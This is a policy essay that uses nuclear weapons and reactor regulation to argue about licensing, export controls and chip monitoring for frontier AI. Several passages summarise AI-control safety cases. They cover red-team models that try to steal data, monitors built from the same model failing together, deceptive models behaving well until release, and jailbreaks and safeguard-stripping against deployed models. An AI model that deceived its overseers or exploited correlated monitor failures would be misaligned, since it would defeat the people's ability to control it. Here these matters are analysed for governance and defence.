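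These methods replaced much weaker ones. Designers of early weapons assumed, without good technical evidence, that heat would melt soldered joints and break the circuit. For some early estimates of the probability of accidental detonation, engineers had no statistics, so they chose component failure rates by judgement. They then multiplied these rates, which made their guesses look more precise than they were.

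The Walske criteria are a strict standard of proof, but they cover only accidents. A warhead that meets them can still destroy a city when the President orders its use, and no official certifies that effect as safe. The government also applied the criteria to its own weapons and could decide how long to tolerate exceptions, which an AI company could not do under a premarket proof rule. Some older designs that fell short of the criteria remained in service for more than twenty years.

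The AI equivalent of an accidental detonation is a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. Limits like Walske's could therefore help a government decide whether its own military AI was reliable enough, which state control does not settle. They would not address a criminal's use of a commercial model that works as intended.

Secrecy makes this kind of evidence hard to share. Hatz describes research by Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. For the more complex technologies, the two sides had to work closely and trust each other, since each risked exposing sensitive information. An AI developer might face the same problem if it had to explain its safeguards to a foreign regulator.

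### How a company gets a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing from the AEC in 1975. The applicant's safety analysis describes the site, the design and how the plant could fail. NRC engineers question it and do some of their own calculations, and the applicant pays for their time. A standing committee of outside experts gives its opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. To grant a licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. It does not demand certainty, but an applicant that fails to provide this assurance cannot operate the plant.

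Much of the analysis concerns a fixed list of accidents. For instance, the applicant might have to assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks and show that emergency cooling will keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C. The safety systems also have to work even if one of their components fails at the same time. As with one-point safety, the applicant assumes the accident happens and has to show that the design contains it.

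Since the 1980s, regulators have also used probabilities more. The once-in-10,000-years figure that Wasil and colleagues cite is a benchmark for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt or break up. The NRC expects new designs to do better, but the figure is not a legal limit for every plant. If each of the about 95 operating reactors in the United States just met the benchmark, one core would be damaged roughly every century.

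The worldwide record is somewhat worse. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those plants differed in design and worked under different regulators, so their record cannot establish the risk of a new American plant, but regulators can check their estimates against it.

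### Where the one-in-10,000 figures come from

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage with fault trees, which start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all happen to cause the event, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one of several routes is enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when each is rare.

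Take an imaginary reactor whose core can overheat in two ways. In the first, the plant loses power from the grid, both backup generators fail, and nobody restores power in time. Suppose that the grid fails once in 20 years, that each generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and that engineers fail to restore power in time in half of such cases. The annual chance is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100,000.

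In the second route, a cooling pipe breaks (a 1 in 1,000 chance per year) and the emergency pumps fail (a 1 in 100 chance), which also comes to 1 in 100,000 per year. Together, the two routes come to 1 in 50,000 per year, one-fifth of the benchmark.

Now suppose both generators are in the same basement, and 1 in 100 grid failures comes with a flood that fills it. The chance of losing both generators rises from 1 in 2,500 to slightly more than 1 in 100. The total chance of core damage becomes about 1 in 3,700 per year, nearly three times the benchmark, even though each generator is as reliable as before when there is no flood. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup generators.

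The first full study of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the MIT engineer who directed it. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from other accidents and natural disasters and made the reactors look extremely safe.

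A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound and an advance. But the committee thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the committee could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It also found that the summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

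Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the core melted. The accident supported the report's finding that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The fault trees had identified the right weaknesses even though nobody could trust the overall risk estimate. A regulator might likewise use an AI developer's estimates mainly to find which safeguard most needs improvement.

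After Three Mile Island, American utilities also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one company could ruin them all. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) proposed this self-regulation as a blueprint for AI companies, which he likewise describes as hostages of one another. He still considers government regulation essential. The nuclear institute's inspections supplemented the licensing that every plant already needed.

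### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer could not draw a complete fault tree of a model. Reactor engineers know what each part of a plant is for and have records of how often pumps and valves fail. A model has a very large number of weights, which don't fail individually the way valves do, and nobody has a complete list of the harmful things the model might do. The Lewis committee could not tell whether estimates for reactors were too high or too low, even though engineers had designed reactors part by part, so a similar estimate for a model deserves even less trust.

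The safeguards around a model are easier to analyse. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to smuggle out sensitive data. Their argument relies on testing the safeguards, not on showing that the agent is well behaved. A team of testers builds models that deliberately try to steal data in a copy of the agent's working environment, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results.

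This resembles one-point safety, because the developer assumes that the model misbehaves and tries to show that no disaster follows. The developer doesn't have to list every reason why a model might misbehave, but still has to know which outcomes to prevent, and data theft is much easier to define than a gradual loss of human control.

Safeguards can also fail together, as when one flood disables two generators in the same basement. If two AI monitors each miss 1 in 100 attempts at theft and their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 10,000 attempts will get past both. But if a company builds both monitors from the same model, a trick that fools one will often fool the other, and close to 1 in 100 could get past both. If the agent attempting the theft is also built from that model, it may be particularly good at finding such a trick.

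Reactor engineers rarely have to deal with failures that are caused deliberately. But a hostile user can try thousands of times to get round an AI model's safeguards, and a deceptive model might behave well until it is out of the laboratory. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts will fail about 100 times in a million. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses the threat from hostile users. Its hypothetical developer measures how much effort testers need to get round the safeguards, estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and keeps updating the estimate after release. Such a case depends on assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they will be, and no one has data on this comparable to the records of reactor pump failures.

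In the Trinity calculation, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that a fire could not spread through the atmosphere because it could not gain energy faster than it lost it. They made this argument without tracing every path the fire might take. A developer can similarly argue that a model cannot contribute to a given attack, whatever the user asks, because it lacks an ability the attack requires.

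The physicists could deliberately overestimate the danger because the size of a nitrogen nucleus suggested an upper limit on how often it would react. Testing an AI model instead gives a lower limit on its ability. A model that solves a problem has at least that much ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or more training. Developers can leave a margin by testing a stronger version of the model, or by rejecting a model that comes close to a dangerous level, but they have no law of physics from which to calculate how large the margin should be.

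Better safety evidence could increase the danger if it encouraged companies to hurry. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because competitors then deploy less mature systems sooner. A regulator can limit this effect by setting the required level of safety before the race begins, so that companies cannot offset better safeguards by releasing more dangerous systems.

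### Whether release has a nuclear counterpart

Gibbons lists three parts of the comparison that researchers have not examined enough, including nuclear and AI safety, and command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power when the head of an AI company decides to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. If releasing a model is like launching a missile, the obvious remedy is to require more people to agree to the release. Nobody proves that a launch is safe, so this part of the comparison doesn't support requiring proof that a model is safe.

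The two experts Gibbons quotes on release wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to a public capability that is generally usable, improvable and potentially transformative. This is plainly right for weapons, since no government has ever offered one for sale to the public.

Reactors are a closer comparison, but a reactor licence covers more than the machine. It names the site and the company, which must get approval before making changes that could significantly affect safety. The reactor's operators need their own licences. The NRC can certify a standard design for many plants, but anyone who wants to build one must still show that it suits the chosen site. Regulators could similarly approve an AI model's general safeguards once, then ask for further evidence from organisations that want to rely on it, such as a hospital or a power company.

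A company that runs a model on its own servers could accept many of these conditions. If it published the weights instead, its evidence would have to cover every version that others might make by retraining the model, whereas a reactor applicant has to provide evidence only for the plant it intends to run.

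## Whether civilian value can be separated from the danger

Businesses have no legitimate use for a nuclear bomb, so the law that forbids companies to own one costs the economy almost nothing. But developers sell frontier models to the public for the same general abilities that make them dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview as "a direct result" of the model's broader capability. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weaknesses in it, so a bank that buys such a model to maintain its own software also gets a tool for breaking into other people's.

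### How much there is to lose

The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and by late 2026 more than a billion people used AI. According to Crunchbase, AI companies received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025.

Nuclear power supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2024, down from a peak of about 17% in the mid-1990s. Horowitz and Kahn's AI Frontiers essay cites a similarly modest share in arguing that weapons are the most geopolitically significant use of the atom. But 9% of the world's electricity is roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours, which would be worth about $160 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. On that rough estimate, civilian nuclear power is worth more than the two AI companies' annual sales,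 although AI revenue is growing much faster and does not count what people gain from free services. Civilian value therefore distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons much more clearly than from nuclear reactors, which governments license.

The size of this value affects each policy differently. When Congress took over fissionable material in 1946, hardly any industry depended on it. A government that took over frontier AI today would have to either close or run a service that very many people use. Nonproliferation would deprive foreign customers, including those in allied countries, of a product they already pay for. Premarket proof would leave the product in private hands, but customers would have to wait until the review ended for whatever a new model adds to those already on sale.

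### The attempt to find a civilian use for nuclear explosions

The United States once tried to find commercial uses for nuclear explosives. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission announced the project in June 1958 and named it after the biblical promise to beat swords into ploughshares. Its planners hoped to dig canals and harbours, cut roads through mountains, and release oil and gas from rock. For Project Chariot, they proposed to make a harbour in Alaska with five explosions totalling 280 kilotons, nearly twenty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

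The AEC conducted 27 Plowshare tests, with 35 detonations, between December 1961 and May 1973. It never dug the Alaskan harbour. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, a 1970 study of a new sea-level canal in Central America found that traffic would not exceed the Panama Canal's capacity until 1995.

Natural gas production was the most promising civilian use of nuclear explosions. In 1967 the Gasbuggy test in New Mexico broke up rock around a gas deposit and raised production to six to eight times its previous rate, but officials in western states worried that such explosions would contaminate gas with radioactive tritium. By 1974 the government and its industrial partners had invested about $82 million in gas tests. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40% of that. Companies were also developing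 hydraulic fracturing, which breaks rock with pressurised fluid, without a nuclear explosion. Plowshare had little support from the public or Congress, and it ended in 1975 (1977 according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) for economic and environmental reasons.

The planners never managed to separate a peaceful explosive from a weapon. The designs were so similar that the AEC could not declassify them, even though it expected civilian industry to need the devices eventually. The same difficulty applies to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bans transfers of "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a country cannot acquire a bomb by claiming it is for excavation.

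Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), offers member countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions under international observation. The charge for the devices was to be as low as possible and exclude research costs. A country could thus have had a harbour dug without ever possessing the explosive. An AI company does something similar when it runs a model on its own servers to answer customers' questions and keeps the weights to itself.

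Article V never produced important civilian benefits. According to a United Nations paper, India, which had not joined the treaty, announced in 1974 that it had exploded a nuclear device "for peaceful purposes". It tested weapons in 1998. The treaty's 2000 review conference concluded that members should interpret Article V in light of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2002). The test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

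Governments could give up peaceful nuclear explosions with little loss because other methods did the same work, often at lower cost. Plowshare, the US programme to develop such explosions, is therefore a poor precedent for giving up frontier AI, which already has paying customers. It is more useful as a warning about forecasts of civilian value, because its keenest promoters worked at the laboratory that designed the explosives and many of the benefits they promised never came. AI developers also promote their own products. Anthropic, for example, estimates that its Mythos 5 model made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster. A regulator should give more weight to what customers do with existing models than to developers' estimates of what the next one will achieve.

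### What enrichment separates, and what might do the same for a model

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. An inspector can measure the enrichment level. A thief who steals ordinary reactor fuel cannot make it explode like a bomb without an enrichment plant.

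The civilian value of nuclear technology can be only partly separated from the danger. Enriching uranium to 4% takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, so a country with a stock of reactor fuel and a centrifuge plant has a considerable head start. This is why inspectors watch the plants as well as the fuel. But engineers have often kept the civilian benefit while removing the dangerous material. The 2000 review conference noted that many research reactors were replacing highly enriched fuel with low-enriched fuel. It also welcomed an agreement to convert 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons into fuel for commercial reactors. By then, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Russia had converted more than 80 tonnes.

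The closest equivalent for AI would be to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for fairly small models. Filtering did not reduce the models' other abilities, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, and an agent that can search the internet may be able to find it on its own.

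More capable models may also work out information that the developer removed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this, but models of its class beat specialised protein models using general biological reasoning. The company warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing the ability would make the model less useful for gene therapy, and nobody knows of a measurable limit, like 5% enrichment for uranium, that would keep the medical use while removing the danger.

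### Mythos and Fable

Developers have relied more on safeguards around the model and on tiered access, giving vetted customers abilities that the public cannot use. Anthropic tried both in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies, a bank and organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding some 150 organisations.

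On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It sold the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted organisations.

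The main difference between them was classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a whole class of safeguards, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

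This protection also diverts many harmless users. Suppose one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and the classifiers divert 5% of sessions. Even if they catch every attacker, 499 of every 500 diverted sessions will be harmless. Most of those users still get a competent answer from the older model, so the loss is usually small. But biologists and security engineers are heavily affected because their work resembles what the classifiers are meant to stop. At launch, Fable 5 diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a narrower system had reduced biology diversions by about 85%.

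The US government disagreed with Anthropic about whether the safeguards were adequate. It imposed the June export controls three days after the release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic responds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could do the same and that the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

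If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the controls kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks over a danger that other products already posed. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but its comparison with those products is the right kind of evidence, because a regulator needs to know how much danger a new model adds. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposes scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Under a rule requiring premarket proof, a regulator would have to settle such a standard before release, and the developer would know what it had to meet.

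Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest Mythos and Fable models are also the same underneath. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore seem to take away very little for much scientific work. The test is weaker evidence of how much value is lost to a researcher who studies dangerous pathogens.

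This is a real separation of uses, but it lasts only while the company controls access, because the classifiers are part of the service and not the model. Low-enriched uranium remains low-enriched after a theft, whereas a thief who took Fable's weights could run the model without its classifiers. In that respect, Fable is more like the arrangement in Article V than like reactor fuel.

Tiered access also reduces the harm from waiting. Between April and June the public went without a Mythos-class model, but the security teams that most needed one could use it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other work and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. The model therefore provided some of its benefits while its protections improved, which is what supporters of premarket proof hope would happen during a required delay. However, this delay was voluntary and lasted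 only about two months, and the company judged the results itself.

### Koonin on why restraint will not last

Koonin calls lasting restraint on AI development "probably unsustainable" because of the benefits countries would have to give up. He argues that nuclear restraint was comparatively easy to sustain because the main use of the weapons is mass destruction, and most countries that gave them up lost something fairly abstract. A country that forgoes more capable AI would also forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth. Doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would all have reasons to object, and Koonin thinks no administration could resist them indefinitely, whatever a treaty required.

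He also thinks that campaigners who oppose AI over jobs, bias, surveillance and energy use mostly object to how people use it, not to American leadership in developing it, so they will not provide lasting support for limits on development. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control and is similarly pessimistic. He thinks AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, partly because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate and because economic and military motives push in the same direction.

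Some recent American policy fits this account. President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. But people who value a technology highly can still want proof of its safety before its release. Koonin also reports that senior economic advisers had argued for releasing frontier models only after someone had shown they were safe.

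Koonin's discussion of climate policy raises a difficulty for his argument. He explains that governments fail to cut emissions because the costs fall immediately on identifiable groups, while the benefits are vague, distant and widely shared. Many of the benefits lost by delaying an AI model are also vague and widely shared. A patient whose cure arrives two years late may never know that a regulator was responsible. AI companies and their investors would know exactly what they had lost, so they would probably lead the opposition. Restraint might be just as hard to sustain, but the opposition would look more like ordinary industrial lobbying than public demand for better medicine.

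Broad benefits also don't guarantee a technology's political survival. Nuclear power provided jobs and supplied industry and millions of households, yet Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident and shut the last three in April 2023. A severe AI accident could likewise turn the public against a product that most people had found useful. Koonin's prediction is more plausible before such an accident than after one.

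His argument also concerns limits on development that would have to last indefinitely and apply worldwide. The public would give up much less under a domestic rule that holds back one model until its developer provides better evidence, especially if the previous model stays on sale.

### Medicines and aircraft

People value medicines and air travel about as highly as any products, yet it has been politically possible for governments to require approval for both. Airlines carry nearly five billion passengers a year in aircraft whose designs regulators have certified. The United States has required proof that new drugs are safe since 1938 and proof that they work since 1962.

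The civilian value of products has put pressure on premarket safety requirements. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested that the FDA was letting them die while it reviewed possible treatments. The agency created faster routes, including accelerated approval in 1992, which let it approve some drugs for serious illnesses based on earlier signs of benefit. It still required evidence before sale. Koonin is right that people who stand to gain will resist delay, but in this case the protesters changed the approval system without abolishing it.

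Governments can also withdraw a valuable product. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly it commercially again until late 2020. The case also shows the limits of approval, since the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the design before either crash.

Drug regulation also offers a way to handle danger that cannot be separated from benefit. The same properties that make morphine useful for severe pain make it addictive and capable of stopping a patient's breathing, so the law controls who may prescribe, dispense and possess it. Restricting Mythos to vetted organisations follows the same reasoning.

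Koonin rejects the comparison with the FDA because the agency examines separate products with identifiable chemical compositions and testable effects. This difference is serious, because a drug trial tests a particular treatment for a particular illness, whereas people use a general AI model for purposes that nobody listed. But drug approval is less precise than this suggests. American doctors can and often do prescribe approved drugs for conditions for which the FDA has never evaluated them. The approval requirement still keeps some bad products off the market, even though it does not cover every use.

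Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues this in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He had overseen more than three million licences to use radio frequencies and concluded that they came to serve the companies that held them. He feared that AI licences would enrich the leading developers in the same way, while freely available models would escape the licensing requirement.

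But a radio licence often gives its holder exclusive use of a frequency, whereas approving one company's AI model would not prevent a regulator from approving another's. The cost of preparing the evidence would still favour large companies, so regulators would have reason to exempt models well below the frontier. Wheeler prefers standards for a product's effects, enforced by a new agency. His example is the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which gave off a weak radio signal and had to meet FCC criteria. This approach is closer to premarket proof than his criticism of licensing suggests, because the manufacturer of such a device has to show that it meets the standard before selling it.

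High civilian value therefore gives governments a reason to prefer licensing to a ban or a state monopoly. A ban would lose all of a model's benefits, including those from uses that nobody considers dangerous. A state monopoly might preserve some of them, but officials would have to decide which companies, hospitals and schools could use the model, and customers could not switch to a competitor if the service was poor. Licensing loses the benefits of models that fail review and delays the benefits of those that pass. Delaying a more valuable model loses more, so high civilian value also favours quick reviews, limited to the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

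A regulator could license the two versions of a model separately. For a version like Fable, the developer would have to show that the safeguards withstand determined attackers among the general public. For a version like Mythos, the developer would have to show how it chooses its customers and how those customers protect their access. Both versions use the same weights, so in either case the developer would also have to show that it can keep them from being stolen.

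## How easily the technology spreads and whether violations can be detected

Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, it protects the public only until someone else has an equally capable model. Nuclear weapons have taken eight decades to reach nine countries, while AI models that anyone can download now match the best commercial ones within months. To slow this spread, a government would need a way to find out who is building which models.

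### Why so few countries have the bomb

The bomb spread despite secrecy. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who recounts the forecast in Asterisk, points out that even countries of modest means, such as Pakistan and North Korea, could build a bomb with enough determination.

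The material for a nuclear weapon was harder to get than the knowledge of how to build one. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a government has to build an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant that extracts plutonium from its spent fuel. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, that much uranium would take up about a litre and a half, which makes it much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

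Weighing nuclear material is imprecise at a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, their accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and seals.

Robichaud thinks so few countries have the bomb mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it, rather than because material is scarce. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporters tightened their rules after India's test in 1974, and governments that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Since that test, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads. This explanation is difficult to separate from the scarcity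 of material, because a government deciding whether to build a bomb had to consider how much time and money the material would take.

Restraint by most countries was enough to keep the number of nuclear arsenals small, because each new arsenal required a government to build its own plants to make weapons material. The same restraint would achieve much less with AI, because if a single developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can obtain the model.

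Nuclear inspectors have been more successful at monitoring facilities that governments declared than at finding secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. But an earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which led governments to give inspectors more access.

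### Four ways a model can spread

Training a new frontier model is the closest equivalent to building a bomb from scratch. It takes a very large number of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and people with rare skills.

Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. An inventory will show that uranium is missing, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

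Developers publish open-weight models for download, so nobody has to steal them. Users can then retrain them, rename them and build them into other products. After a joint investigation with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. It also reported that anyone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

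A developer can also imitate a model without having its weights, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The House committee says major Chinese developers did this to American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a user is. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to this practice, but that share is hard to establish because Chinese laboratories also do original research and publish it.

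A policy that stops one of these routes may leave the others open. Restricting chips makes it harder to train a frontier model and, to a lesser extent, to imitate one. Better security prevents theft, and checks on customers make imitation harder. Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these measures can stop anyone from getting them.

### How long a lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open-weight model came out with the date a commercial model first reached the same score. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the frontier had passed its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

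Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model's. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average would be six months. Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

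Governments worry more about hacking ability than about general scores, and for hacking the lag is around half a year. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The House committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. These figures differ less than they appear to, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open model comes out.

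The computing needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (individual additions and multiplications) to train GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took less than a quarter as many operations to train and scored much higher. A more recent comparison suggests an even steeper fall. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored nearly as well as GPT-5 had less than six months earlier, with about a tenth of the computing. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi's developers could learn from everything published in between.

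The price of using a model of a given ability also falls over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that one open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a standard index, at 30% of the price.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on servers in the United States, for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and it estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so the spread of these models would not appear in trade statistics.

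### Chips compared with uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can detect large collections of chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and that very few companies can make the chips.

The supply of advanced AI chips is, if anything, easier to control than the supply of nuclear material, because fewer suppliers are involved. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, while one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three companies make the fast memory used with the processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and could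 halt production if tracking failed.

But inspecting a chip reveals less than inspecting uranium. An inspector can tell from uranium's enrichment level whether it suits a power plant or a bomb, while the same chip can train a model that designs pathogens or one that recommends films. A chip can also train one model after another, whereas uranium in one warhead can't be used in a second at the same time. And a model's weights can be moved elsewhere without moving the chip that trained it.

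The number of chips needed for a given AI ability also changes much faster than the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. The IAEA has used the same "significant quantities" of nuclear material for decades. If the computing needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the number of chips they treated as significant and watch more and more sites.

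They would also start with an incomplete account of who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, though nobody has shown that such sites exist.

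### What inspectors could find

An inspector searching for a secret data centre would look for its power supply and cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for sites of different sizes, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | What an outside observer could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually recognisable in satellite images |
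| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, in which an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the table assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

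Inspectors could learn much more at a site its owner has declared. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let them monitor power use, heat and network traffic. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. If inspectors were still unsure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

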